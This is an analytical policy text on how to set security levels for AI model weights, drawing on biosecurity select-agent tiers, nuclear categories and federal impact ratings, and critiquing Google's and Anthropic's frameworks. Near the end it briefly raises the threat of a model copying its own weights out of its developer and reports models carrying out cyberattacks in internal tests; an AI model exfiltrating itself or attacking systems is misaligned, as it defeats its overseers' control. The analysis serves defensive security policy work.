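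The accident and theft classifications can rank the same agents in opposite orders.

| Agent | NIH risk group | Select agent rules of 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 2 | Tier 1 |
| *Coccidioides* fungi, which cause valley fever | 3 | Removed from the list |
| Lassa virus | 4 | On the list, outside Tier 1 |
| Ebola virus | 4 | Tier 1 |

Anthrax rarely passes from person to person, and antibiotics can treat it. *Safety Training for Biological Threat Agents* (2021), a guide for laboratory staff, rates its laboratory risk as "medium". But an attacker can expose people in ways a laboratory accident would not, and letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States in 2001. *Coccidioides* is more dangerous than anthrax to the staff who grow it, but CDC removed it from the select agent list because licensed treatments exist and many infected people have no noticeable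 symptoms.

A developer could make the equivalent mistake by basing the security of weights on the harm a model might do by accident. A customer-service model that often gives bad medical advice may need a lot of safety work, but a thief would gain nothing from its mistakes. Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels, but a level meant to protect against theft is more like the select agent rules.

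### How officials chose the Tier 1 agents

The Federal Experts Security Advisory Panel's *Recommendations Concerning the Select Agent Program* (2010) explains how the government drew up the first Tier 1 list. More than 60 federal specialists in science, public health, law enforcement, security and intelligence scored all 82 select agents against 20 criteria. CDC describes a two-part analysis. Biologists judged how much harm an attack with each agent could do. Experts from the defence, homeland security and justice departments judged the risk of deliberate misuse, including whether anyone had weaponized the agent and whether states or other adversaries were known to be interested in it. Only agents that scored highly on both parts qualified for Tier 1.

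CDC published the 20 criteria after laboratories asked to see them. They include ease of production, death rates and cleanup costs, and none mentions adversary interest. A laboratory could therefore check much of the reasoning about harm but little of the reasoning about who wanted the agent.

Botulinum toxin shows how much undisclosed information can matter. The panel declined to recommend it for Tier 1 on 2 November 2010, but did so on 20 December after further thought and "additional information from the intelligence community". The toxin hadn't changed in those seven weeks. The panel did not say what the new information was, so it may have concerned someone's ability to produce the toxin rather than their wish to have it.

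Commenters objected that botulinum neurotoxin didn't belong in Tier 1 with Ebola virus because it can't multiply or infect anyone. CDC kept it there because someone could use it to cause mass casualties. The objection would have been a good one if the tiers ranked agents by the risk of accidental infection, but it has less force when ranking them by the risk of attack, because a poison can kill many people without spreading between them.

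Outside Tier 1, hazard matters more. CDC added the Lujo and Chapare viruses to the select agent list although some commenters saw no valid evidence that terrorists could use them effectively. The agency answered that both had caused high rates of illness and death. But past weapons research could also help keep an agent on the list, as it did for the bacterium that causes Q fever, which seldom kills.

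Some of the comments CDC received resemble the marginal-risk argument about AI models. Commenters argued that guarding laboratories more closely would do little for public safety because several Tier 1 bacteria live in the environment. CDC's published reply about one of them, the bacterium that causes tularemia, mentions its low infectious dose, its durability and its history as a weapon, none of which addresses its availability outside laboratories. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, had adopted the principle that the list should be limited to agents that someone could use as a weapon and for which better security could reduce that risk. The second condition takes the commenters' point into account, and a closed model that open ones have fully matched would fail it, however dangerous the model was.

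CDC also considered what someone could turn an agent into. It decided that a weakened strain of anthrax did not belong in Tier 1, but kept it on the select agent list because someone could use it to recreate a fully dangerous strain. A model trained on filtered data is similar if a thief could restore the missing ability. CDC's approach would give such a model less protection than the unfiltered version, but more than a harmless one.

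### What a regulator could borrow from Tier 1

The Tier 1 method's most useful feature for protecting model weights is probably that it separates the two judgements. Specialists in biology or hacking could rate a model's hazard, while security agencies could rate the risk of theft and misuse using information that developers never see. The developer would need to know only the resulting level. Without this separation, developers mostly assess the threat themselves from public reports and whatever officials tell them.

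Germs also resemble model weights in that a thief can take a small sample, leaving the laboratory's stock almost untouched, and grow more from it. But growing germs takes skill and equipment, and a thief can't send them to a thousand people in an afternoon, as he could with weights.

Hazard scores would be harder to produce for AI models than for biological agents. The specialists could draw on decades of medical records, and a biological agent's properties change slowly. CDC reviews its list every two years and has revised it since 2012. Most estimates put open models less than a year behind closed ones, so a model's hazard could disappear well before a review on that schedule. A new model could also go on sale and become outdated before its first review.

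Tier 1 also covers economic harm, while AI frameworks mostly leave open whether such harm counts. The definition of Tier 1 expressly includes damage to the economy, and the panel included the virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease, which attacks livestock. A regulator could cite this as a precedent for counting economic harm from a stolen model. It would be a weak precedent for protecting a chip-design model from a rival state, because an outbreak destroys herds, whereas a rival's better chips may leave the owner's country poorer only relative to the rival.

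### Sandia's attractiveness to adversaries

Before Tier 1 existed, Gaudioso and Salerno of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory known mainly for its work on nuclear weapons, had proposed graded security for pathogens. Their *Conceptual framework for biosecurity levels* called for protection to increase with "the attractiveness of the pathogens to adversaries". It derived an agent's security risk from the consequences of its use and from its weaponization potential, meaning how practical it would be to produce and use as a weapon, so judging attractiveness did not depend on watching potential thieves.

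The leprosy bacterium scores low on both usability as a weapon and the consequences of an attack, because it is hard to produce, isn't very contagious, and causes a curable disease. *Coccidioides* is moderately usable as a weapon, but the consequences would be low to moderate because few infections become life-threatening. Gaudioso and Salerno expected only a very small number of agents to need more security than federal rules then required, and thought less would be enough for the rest.

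A later version of the Sandia approach has four classes of malicious-use risk. The top class, "extreme", is for agents that would otherwise rate as high but no longer exist in nature, such as the smallpox virus. Anyone who wants such an agent has to get it from a laboratory or make it, so the laboratory's security matters more. By the same reasoning, a dangerous model would belong in a higher class while no open model could match it, and in a lower class once one could.

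Weaponization potential also has an AI counterpart, which is how much a thief would need besides the weights to cause harm. A thief usually needs less for hacking than for biology.

Despite its name, attractiveness in this sense is close to what this reference calls model hazard. It works as a measure of interest for germs because few people have reason to steal anthrax except to hurt someone, so an agent that makes a poor weapon attracts few thieves. But weights have many ordinary uses, and a rival company might badly want a video generator or a programming model that couldn't be made into a weapon. The Sandia method would miss the company's interest, though a regulator concerned only with public harm could regard that as an advantage.

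*A BW risk assessment* (Salerno, Gaudioso and colleagues, 2004) combined a historical overview of biological weapons activity with a technical analysis of what it takes to develop and use them. A similar study of model weights would have to rely almost entirely on technical analysis, because there is no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model from its developer's own systems.

### Nuclear categories and attractiveness levels

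The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommends how countries should protect nuclear material, which it sorts into three categories. The category depends on the element, the amount, how enriched any uranium is, and whether the material has been irradiated in a reactor. Category I, which gets the strictest protection, starts at two kilograms of unirradiated plutonium, or five kilograms of uranium-235 in unirradiated uranium enriched to 20% or more in that isotope. Smaller amounts fall into Categories II and III. An international treaty, the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, contains a nearly identical table of categories.

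The US Department of Energy, which owns most of the country's weapons material, also takes the material's form into account. Its attractiveness levels run from A, for assembled weapons, to E, and reflect how easily someone could process the material into a nuclear explosive. Under the table the department long used, the same four kilograms of plutonium could fall into any of four categories:

| Form of the plutonium | Attractiveness level | Category for 4 kg |
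|---|---|---|
| Metal | B | I |
| High-grade oxide | C | II |
| Residues that need extensive processing | D | III |
| Highly radioactive material | E | IV |

The IAEA's basic table would put the first three in Category I, because it doesn't distinguish between forms of unirradiated plutonium.

The department uses "attractiveness" to describe how useful a material would be to a thief who wanted a bomb. Theyardstick is not the material's price or how many people have tried to steal it. A laboratory's platinum has no attractiveness level, even though a burglar might prefer it because it is easy to sell.

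One reason to define attractiveness this way is that motives are hard to measure. The National Academies' *Improving the Assessment of the Proliferation Risk of Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2013) examined a related problem, the risk that a country would use its own civilian nuclear programme to make weapons. A country's effort would depend on its motivation, but few countries have built nuclear weapons, and those that did worked in secret, so there was very little data for estimating a probability. Analysts of weight theft have the same difficulty with state attackers, though nuclear authorities can at least measure the physical properties of plutonium instead.

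AI developers could rank what they protect by how much processing a thief would still have to do. A scale like the department's would put a finished model above an early checkpoint, and the checkpoint above a description of the training method, even if all three could eventually lead to the same dangerous model. The levels would depend on the thief, however, because a large AI company could finish training a checkpoint far more easily than a criminal gang could.

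Nuclear security's quantity thresholds don't apply to model weights. A nuclear site can divide its stock so that no single theft yields enough for a weapon, and it can measure what it holds to see whether any is missing. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so a developer can't discover a theft by checking that the file is still there. Police might recover stolen plutonium before anyone uses it, but a developer can't recall a copied file.

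A model's hazard is also much less stable than nuclear categories, because it can change when a competitor publishes something, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays the same.

### The design basis threat

Nuclear authorities deal with attackers separately, through a design basis threat, an official description of the attackers a site must be able to defeat, including their numbers, weapons, training and help from insiders. A government agency writes it using intelligence, and the site's operator designs its defences to match. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission writes it for commercial sites. The commission's public regulation describes, among other things, a well-trained force that can attack in several teams with help from an insider. The commission keeps more precise details secret.

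The commission applies its design basis threat for theft to sites with enough weapons-usable material, and the operator doesn't have to prove that a particular group wants that material. The commission therefore uses hazard to decide which sites need this protection and information about attackers to decide how strong it must be.

A similar division could work for weights. Capability tests would identify the dangerous models, and a government agency would say which attackers their developers must be able to stop. RAND has already written much of what such an agency would need, since OC3, OC4 and OC5 describe attackers by their people, time and money. But RAND can't order a company to defend itself against them. An agency could also use secret intelligence to choose the attackers, without telling the developer where the information came from.

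American rules don't require owners of nuclear power plants to build in protection against an attack by an "enemy of the United States", including a foreign government, because national defence is the government's job. SL4 and SL5, by contrast, are defined in terms of state attackers. A government that applied the nuclear approach in full to model weights would either take over part of their defence or accept that developers need not stop states, which are among the attackers who could do most with a stolen model.

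Governments may also be slow to update their assessment of the threat. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Department of Energy took 20 months to issue a new design basis threat, in May 2003, and it issued a tougher one in October 2004. The plutonium was as dangerous as before, so both changes reflected what officials believed about attackers. Many AI models have a useful life of less than 20 months.

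Guards at a nuclear site also need to hold off attackers only until help arrives. Someone copying weights might finish before the developer notices, so a government promise to send help would be less useful.

### Impact levels for federal information

The US government bases its protection of unclassified information on the harm a security failure would cause. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually called FIPS 199, has three levels of impact. Unauthorised disclosure has low impact if it could have a "limited" adverse effect on "organizational operations, organizational assets, or individuals", moderate impact if the effect could be "serious", and high impact if it could be "severe or catastrophic". Deaths, life-threatening injuries and major financial losses count as high impact.

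Agencies rate the impact of disclosure separately from that of tampering or loss of access. In one of NIST's examples, a power plant's control system is rated high for tampering and loss of access, but only moderate for disclosure. An intruder could do great damage by altering its sensor data but would learn little from reading it. The impacts of stealing and sabotaging model weights may likewise differ.

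Another example is a computer system for large government purchases. It holds sensitive contract information, whose disclosure would have a moderate impact, and routine administrative information, whose disclosure would have a low impact. NIST rates the whole system moderate because it uses the highest rating of anything stored there. A separate NIST standard, *Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS 200)*, then requires a minimum set of protective measures for each level. Under the same method, a server with both an old AI model and a new, dangerous one would need the protection required for the new one.

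The impact ratings don't include the chance of an attack. NIST wants agencies to combine them with information about threats and vulnerabilities when they assess risk. NIST's *Tips and Techniques for Systems* explains that an agency tailors the initial set of measures to the system's circumstances. The agency can therefore consider attackers, but it starts from the same set whether or not anyone has shown an interest in the system.

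A developer could easily borrow this arrangement, because it can estimate impact without secret intelligence. But NIST's definitions would need to change, because they combine the owner's losses with harm to other people. A company that sells AI-generated videos could rate its model as high impact because a theft would ruin the company. A university might give its virus model the same rating because someone could use it to kill people. A regulator who wanted to treat the two differently would have to exclude the owner's financial losses.

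The three levels are also coarse for AI. A theft that could lead to a few deaths and one that could lead to a pandemic both count as high impact, even though NIST tells agencies to consider "the overall national interest". RAND's SL3, SL4 and SL5 differ greatly in cost, and the FIPS 199 rating would not help anyone choose among them.

### High value assets

Federal agencies give some systems extra attention by designating them as high value assets. *Strengthening the Cybersecurity of Federal Agencies by enhancing the High Value Asset* (Mulvaney, 2018), written by the head of the White House budget office, set out the rules for civilian agencies. It replaced a single definition with three categories, any one of which is enough for designation. The first covers systems that an agency needs for its essential work, and the second covers systems that help keep the civilian government secure. The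 third, "informational value", covers information that is "of high value to the Government or its adversaries".

Because of the word "or", an adversary's interest can be sufficient even if the agency has little use for the information. Suppose the purchasing system in NIST's example also contained a list of every supplier of parts for civilian satellites. The agency could replace the list in a day and might estimate that disclosing it would have only moderate impact. A foreign intelligence service might still want the list to choose which companies to spy on. The agency could designate the system as a high value asset without changing the impact rating.

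Official definitions of high value assets have differed on whether to emphasize harm or adversary interest. *High Value Assets (HVAs)*, a federal guide for technology officials, defines them by the significant impact that misuse could have on national security, the economy or the public. One of several definitions in a NIST glossary covers assets "of particular interest to potential or actual adversaries" and doesn't mention harm. Mulvaney's categories allow agencies to use either reason. His memo also lets the budget office and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) directly designate an agency's systems, based on the potential impact on national security.

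The designation brings additional duties. DHS decides how often someone must assess the system, and CISA's *BOD 18-02* describes a move towards assessments that imitate the methods of advanced attackers. CISA's *Securing High Value Assets* (2018) advises on protective measures. If an agency decides not to fix a weakness that an assessment finds, Mulvaney requires its head to sign a letter explaining why and accepting the risk.

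A government could treat AI models the same way, setting a minimum level by hazard and raising it for a model that a foreign state especially wants. It could also easily copy the signed letter, which would make one named person responsible for a decision to leave weights at a lower level. The main difficulty is deciding who would designate the models. A federal agency can ask intelligence officials what adversaries are looking for, and DHS can overrule it if it fails to designate something important. A private developer has an incentive not to designate its own model, because doing so would bring only costs and inspections.

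### The methods applied to AI models

The table below applies the three approaches to five of the models discussed earlier. "Yes" means the model would qualify for the strictest treatment or, under the federal approach, for a high impact rating or extra protection. The answers are rough judgements because officials did not design any of these approaches for model weights.

| Model | Biosecurity: high on both harm and misuse risk | Nuclear: easily turned into a means of mass harm | Federal: high impact, or valued by adversaries |
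|---|---|---|---|
| Leading video generator | No | No | Yes, because of the owner's loss |
| University virus model | Only if security agencies think misuse is likely | Yes, for a thief with a laboratory | Yes, because of possible deaths |
| Model that can automate AI research | Probably | Unclear, because the thief must first build something else with it | Yes |
| Chip-design model | Only if a rival's progress counts as devastating | No | Yes, because a rival state wants it |
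| Old dangerous model that open ones have matched | Probably not | Yes, as before | Probably not |

The federal approach includes the most models because any single reason is enough to qualify. Mulvaney tells agencies with many high value assets to rank them using a DHS method, so that they can decide which to protect first. An AI regulator that adopted this approach would also need a ranking, or it would have to demand expensive security for almost every commercially successful model.

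The nuclear approach works poorly for the old model because it ignores copies that are freely available elsewhere. Nuclear authorities rarely have to consider this, since plutonium is not freely available. Subtracting what thieves could already do without stealing the model, as the definition of model hazard requires, would correct the problem.

The biosecurity approach is the most selective, but it handles the university's virus model poorly. The model's potential for harm is plain from its training data, but the second score depends on what security agencies know about possible thieves. If the agencies have never heard of the model, they may rate the risk of misuse as low only because they have no reports about it. Botulinum toxin stayed out of Tier 1 until new intelligence arrived, but it already had some protection because it was on the select agent list, whereas a university model that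 no regulator has listed might have none.

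## Setting the level by the attackers whom a theft would make dangerous

Google and Anthropic have both defended moderate security for models that could help terrorists build weapons. They argue that the people who would gain most from such a model are too weak to steal it, while attackers strong enough to steal it would gain little. This is the matching rule, which sets the level by those attackers who could both steal the weights and do serious harm with them:

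required level = highest capacity among attackers whose theft would add serious harm

Capacity here means the number, on RAND's scale, of the strongest operation an attacker would mount against the model. Suppose a model would let small terrorist groups, which can manage only OC2 operations, kill thousands of people. Crime syndicates at OC3 and states at OC4 would use the model only for things they can already do. The rule then requires SL2. If the model would also make states much more dangerous, the rule requires SL4.

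The rule needs less information than an estimate of expected harm, because the developer doesn't have to guess how often each attacker will try. But it treats a security level as either stopping an attacker or not. In the invented example of the biological model, 30% of criminal attempts succeeded at SL2, which was the main reason for moving to SL3. A developer that assumed SL2 stops criminals would miss that reason.

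### Google's levels and reasons

Version 3.1 of Google's framework, published in April 2026, recommends a security level for each of five capability thresholds.

| What the model can do | Level | Google's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, adding severe harm | 2+ | A leak could do great damage, but the people the model would help most are unlikely to be thieves of OC3 strength |
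| Help with major cyberattacks enough to add severe harm | 2+ | States might want the model, but automated defence and adaptation by society should limit the harm |
| Change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings enough to add severe harm | 2+ | The harm would come slowly, and society can defend itself |
| Speed up AI progress well beyond historical rates | 3 | A thief could advance to more powerful models, but the speed-up depends on more than the weights |
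| Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon have far more powerful models, perhaps with no effective defence against them |

Google's reason for the weapons threshold follows the matching rule most closely. Google accepts that a leak "could be highly damaging", because defences against some of these weapons are hard to build. It sets the level below SL3 only because of who would be trying to steal the model. A rule based on hazard alone would probably put the same model at SL4 or SL5.

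For hacking, Google writes that such models "might be of interest to well-resourced state actors", yet it recommends the same 2+, so it clearly doesn't think attacker interest is enough to raise the level. It expects defenders to limit the damage and concludes that more security would hold back innovation too much, but it doesn't claim that a state would do little harm with the model. If the defences came too late, the matching rule would point to SL4 or higher, because the states that want the model could both steal it and use it.

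For a model that can automate AI research, the most dangerous users, such as major states, are also highly capable of stealing it. SL4 would stop most states' ordinary operations, but some states could mount an OC5 operation, and Google doesn't explain why it stops at SL4. Google gives the lower research threshold only SL3, partly because it expects faster progress to come from models working inside a larger system of tools and procedures. Someone who stole the weights wouldn't get the rest of that system.

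Google's examples of what level 2+ adds to SL2 include a team that looks for insider threats, background checks on staff with sensitive access, and round-the-clock incident response. These measures are aimed at some of the OC3 attackers that SL3 should stop, such as insiders and major criminal groups, but are not guaranteed to stop them.

In version 3.0, from September 2025, Google recommended SL2 for weapons, hacking and manipulation. In version 3.1 it raised all three to SL2+ but kept its reasons almost word for word, and it left the levels for AI research unchanged. The old reasons fit the new level poorly. If the people who would gain from a weapons model can't mount an OC3 operation, it isn't obvious why the model needs extra protection from well-resourced criminals. In its list of changes, Google says only that SL2+ protects against non-state actors and insiders. *Google DeepMind's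 Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the change because people increasingly recognise insiders as a serious risk to AI companies.

Google describes its levels as the minimum that the whole field should apply, and says its own security may often exceed them. Other security considerations can raise a level, so a hacking model might get more than level 2+ if governments badly want it, but the framework doesn't specify how much interest would be enough.

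In July 2026, Google DeepMind's policy page, *The Frontier Safety Framework*, still listed version 3.1 as the latest. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. This suggests that Google's newest model hadn't reached the threshold for SL3.

### The attackers in Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) lists the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard should stop, instead of choosing a RAND level. They include politically motivated hackers, organised criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. The standard leaves out states that specifically target Anthropic, along with about ten other groups with state-level resources. Anthropic's reason is that further testing should confirm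 that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". This is probably the clearest published statement of the matching rule.

In the policy's thresholds for weapons, the people a model would help also resemble the thieves the required security standard should stop. A model needs ASL-3 security once it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons capable of mass harm. Anthropic expected to require the next standard, ASL-4, for a model that could substantially help a state weapons programme with moderate resources. For a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress, Anthropic required at least ASL-4 security, which would protect against theft by states.

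Anthropic also planned to check that strong attackers would gain little from stealing a model. Whenever it moved a model up to ASL-3, it would run another assessment to confirm that the model didn't need ASL-4. However, this assessment covered only abilities that had a threshold in the policy, and hacking had none. Anthropic listed hacking as an ability to keep studying, partly because defenders might benefit from it too. A model could therefore pass the assessment even if it would help a state carry out cyberattacks.

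The tests might also underestimate what a strong thief could do. Anthropic tested models without their safety training and allowed for improvements that someone might make after a theft, but only those that a moderately resourced group could manage without secret knowledge or large amounts of specially built infrastructure. A state might be able to do much more with the same weights.

### Employees with access to the weights

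On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the protection against its own staff that its ASL-3 standard requires. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign state. After the change, it also excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defined as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. These are the employees best placed to steal a model. The standard still covered other employees.

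A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the company's reasons in its list of past changes. In the weapons scenario behind ASL-3, large numbers of people get a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards that works for almost any request, than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights, so those employees added little to the risk. The scenario for AI research involved a model sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

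These reasons are stronger for an employee who keeps the weights than for one who publishes them. A single leak would give many people the kind of unguarded model that worries Anthropic. Even if a jailbreak is more likely, the company can fix it after discovering it, whereas a leaked copy stays available. A small number of employees can also together pose a large risk. If 100 people had access to the weights and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of stealing them in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 10% a year.

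Anthropic (2026) called the change "a minor revision, amending a footnote". The company activated the ASL-3 standard on 22 May, eight days after the change took effect, and critics objected that it had loosened a requirement just before having to meet it. The timing doesn't show why Anthropic made the change, because a company about to apply a standard has good reason to reread it and might find either a requirement that serves no purpose or one that it can't meet. In its explanation, Anthropic doesn't say whether its security would have satisfied the old wording.

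Google moved in the opposite direction a year later, when it added protection against insiders to its security level for models that could aid a weapons attack. The two companies seem to disagree about how much theft by an employee could contribute to such an attack, although both say that these models would most help people with limited resources or training.

### Anthropic's policy since 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 to separate its own plans from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, from July, as current on 2 December. Under that version, a developer should make a strong argument that particular kinds of attacker won't become much more dangerous, whether by using the model as customers or through theft of its weights. This standard replaces the list of required measures that previously defined future security.

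Anthropic recommends precautions against "opportunistic theft" for a model that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. It recommends roughly SL4 for a model that could replace the rare experts who can design new weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. It imagines a well-resourced team using that model, such as one with millions of dollars and several recent PhD graduates from top programmes. Anthropic unilaterally promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for such a model.

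It also recommends roughly SL4 for models that automate or dramatically accelerate important research. Developers of these models should consider attackers supported by the most capable states. They should also ensure that malicious employees, even those with the greatest possible access, can't use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says access should be limited even for a company's own chief executive. These recommendations are much stricter than the 2025 standard, though they apply to more capable models.

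The exact level depends on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime. Anthropic says attackers inside one "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". Suppose two rival companies both have to follow enforced rules on security and dangerous uses. If one stole the other's model, the thief would still have to guard the copy and refuse to help terrorists, so the public might suffer little harm. The owner could lose a great deal, and the thief's interest could be just as strong, but neither fact would raise the required level.

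This exemption makes sense only if the thief obeys the rules after the theft. A company willing to break into a competitor's servers may also be willing to hide the stolen model from inspectors. The regime would therefore have to find secret copies or punish thieves heavily enough to deter them. No such regime yet binds all the leading AI powers, so a developer that followed the recommendation would have to count those powers' intelligence agencies as attackers.

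If the security level depends on the strongest plausible attackers, roughly SL4 security may be too low. A model that automates AI research is an obvious target for the top-priority operations that SL5 is meant to stop. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that such a model might need more than ASL-4. Its current plans include research into protecting weights from the world's best-resourced attackers, which suggests it sees the problem.

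The recommendation for research models is no longer hypothetical. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic said in a stock-market filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI research. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. According to a document from the day before, Anthropic didn't consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

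The two statements are compatible, as Zinner points out, but they leave it unclear which weights need SL4. The threshold can depend partly on the company's expected progress, but a thief gets only the model they steal. If the acceleration will come from future models, stealing today's weights might not give anyone else the same advantage. Anthropic could reasonably build SL4 protection now and apply it when the future models start training.

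### The claims behind moderate security

The case for protecting a weapons-capable model at about SL2 or SL3 rests on four claims:

- The harm comes mainly through weak attackers, such as small terrorist groups.
- Weak attackers can't steal weights that have moderately good protection.
- Attackers strong enough to steal the weights would do little more harm than they can already.
- Thieves keep what they steal.

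The model would need a higher security level if a weak group could steal the weights, if the weights would make a strong group much more dangerous, or if a strong group might steal them and pass them to a weak one.

Outsiders can check some of this by testing the model, but they can't easily check a company's opinion of what terrorists can steal. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises Google for relying on internal judgement and for not saying when or how outside experts would take part. Anthropic requires an outside review of its risk reports in some cases, such as when a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version omits information readers would need to judge the risk.

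### Who would become more dangerous

Models that help people make weapons plausibly benefit mainly weak attackers when the weapons are known ones, because established state programmes can already make those. But a model that meets a threshold about people with few resources may also help stronger attackers. Google recommends a security level for only one weapons threshold, which concerns people with low to medium resources. A model that also helped a state programme would reach the same threshold and get the same recommended level, 2+, unless Google decided to go further. Anthropic avoids this problem with a separate threshold for designing new weapons.

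A state might also have excellent hackers but no biological weapons programme. It could steal the model and use it to gain much of the expertise it lacked. The claim that strong thieves would gain little is therefore most plausible for states that are good at both hacking and making weapons. A state might still decide not to use a contagious weapon that could kill its own people, but that decision would depend on its intentions, which can change with its leaders.

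For hacking, the claim is mostly wrong, since states can use a model against far more targets than a small group can. Google replies that defenders will have AI too. Security teams have used Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws, which partly supports this reply, but the Firefox experiment with GLM-5.3 suggests that attackers can exploit a fix before users receive it.

A general-purpose model makes the judgement harder because one set of weights contains all its abilities. The security level must be at least the highest that any single ability requires. It may need to be higher, because a thief can do several kinds of harm. Suppose officials consider 1,000 units of added harm serious, and a state could use a stolen model to add 400 through hacking, 400 through manipulation and 400 through weapons research. None of these reaches 1,000 alone, but together they come to 1,200. Frameworks that assess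 each ability separately could miss the combined harm.

### Whether weak attackers could get the weights

A group that can't steal a model itself could pay someone who can. The team in Anthropic's example of new weapons has millions of dollars, enough to pay for an OC3 operation even if it has no hackers. It would still have to find criminals willing and able to do the job. Many criminals would avoid working for terrorists, if only because it would bring far more police attention, but the buyer wouldn't have to reveal its purpose.

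Both companies' standards partly meet this objection. Anthropic's ASL-3 is supposed to stop organised criminals, whoever employs them, and Google's 2+ adds defences against well-resourced groups outside government. In its stated reasoning, though, Google considers only whether the people who would use the model could steal it themselves, not whether they could hire someone to steal it.

A weak group could also recruit an employee. If Anthropic's 2025 standard does not cover theft by employees with access to the weights, a terrorist group with one sympathiser among them might steal the weights even if a crime syndicate without an insider would fail.

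AI may be making weak attackers stronger. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview could automatically identify severe software flaws, and that Anthropic had since developed two more successors to its Claude Mythos 5 model. In UK AISI and CAISI's simulated network attack, the strongest closed US models completed most of the steps on average. One long attempt with an earlier model cost $85, so the $10,000 budget of an OC2 operation would pay for more than a hundred attempts at that price.

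These results don't show that an amateur with a chatbot could defeat level 2+. The simulated network was undefended, and closed models have safeguards and monitoring that can block a criminal's account. But open models are only months behind closed ones at hacking, and nobody can monitor how people use their own copies. An individual who counted as OC2 in 2024 may soon be able to do some of what then took a professional team.

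Google says that its levels follow RAND's goals rather than its lists of measures, and that it expects the measures for each level to change substantially. SL2 should therefore keep stopping individual hackers, even if that takes much better protection than it did in 2024. This works only if the company keeps testing its defences against attackers who use current AI. A developer that met a 2024 checklist and never revisited it could have a model labelled SL2 that no longer stopped OC2 operations.

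Google's April 2026 version of its claim about weak thieves is almost identical to the September 2025 version, though Google published it ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The extra measures in 2+ may reflect concern about AI-assisted attackers, but that reason isn't in the framework. Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses in their own systems, and they can see the code and settings that an outsider has to discover. How much this offsets the attackers' gain is still uncertain.

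The levels for different abilities also affect one another. Suppose a crime syndicate steals a model that is very good at hacking and then leaks it. Weak groups could use it to attack other developers, including one that protects a weapons model at level 2+. Google's level for hacking models may be adequate given the direct damage from a leak, but too low given the further thefts the leak would make easier.

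A model might also copy its own weights out of the company, and Google notes that security measures protect against this too. Such a model would resemble an insider, since it runs on the developer's systems and may have permission to use its tools. A list of human attackers could leave this possibility out. SC Media reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of a related risk, that models might tamper with an organisation's systems, from "very low" to "low". The company cited recent incidents, including one in which three of its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. These reports do not show that a model has tried to steal its own weights.

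### Onward transfer

The matching rule can fail even if each attacker is judged correctly, because the thief and the person who does the harm may be different. A state might sell stolen weights to an ally, a criminal might sell them to anyone, and either might lose them to another hacker. Onward transfer covers all of these. To include it, a developer has to add the harm that later holders could do:

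harm from a theft = harm by the thief + P(transfer) × harm by those who receive the weights

Suppose a state would add no harm with a weapons model, but terrorists would add 50,000 units of harm if they obtained it. If officials consider 1,000 units of expected harm serious, a 2% chance that the state passes the model to terrorists is enough to make it a dangerous thief. The threshold was 42% in the earlier example because that calculation also counted how rarely states try to steal the model and how much SL4 costs. Anyone applying the matching rule has to decide how likely a transfer must be before it counts, and neither Google nor Anthropic gives a figure.

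States have good reasons to keep stolen weights secret, but doing so takes skill. The NSA is among the world's most capable intelligence agencies and had strong reasons to protect its hacking tools, but in April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published some of them. Within a month, other attackers used one to spread WannaCry, a malicious program that locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries.

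Weights may be harder to pass on usefully, because a small group would struggle to get the chips to run a frontier model. Getting chips is less of an obstacle for a specialised biological model that runs on one graphics chip.

A transfer also matters only while the stolen model is ahead of the models anyone can download. If a state has a 10% chance of losing its copy each year, and open models catch up after six months, the chance that the copy leaks before then is about 5%. A developer can therefore worry less about states that might eventually lose their copy, and more about thieves who publish or sell immediately. This reasoning is less useful for biological weapons, because nobody has established how far open models lag in the relevant abilities.

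The companies' published reasons mostly judge attackers by what they would do with a stolen model themselves. Anthropic excluded targeted state attacks from ASL-3 because the model wouldn't make those states more dangerous, but this doesn't address the worry that a state might steal the model and then lose it to someone else. Google mentions the damage a leak could do, but bases its level on whether the people who would benefit could carry out the theft. Anthropic comes closest to addressing the worry when it argues that dangerous users are more likely to get an unguarded model through a jailbreak. That may be true, but better protection against either jailbreaks or leaks doesn't remove the risk of the other.

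Anthropic's newer wording could cover cases where stolen weights pass from the thief to someone else. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic asks developers to argue that individuals and small teams won't become much more dangerous "via theft of model weights". It doesn't say that those individuals must be the thieves, so a developer who took the wording literally would have to consider a theft by a state followed by a leak. But the measures Anthropic suggests are aimed at opportunistic theft, so it probably had thieves weaker than states in mind.

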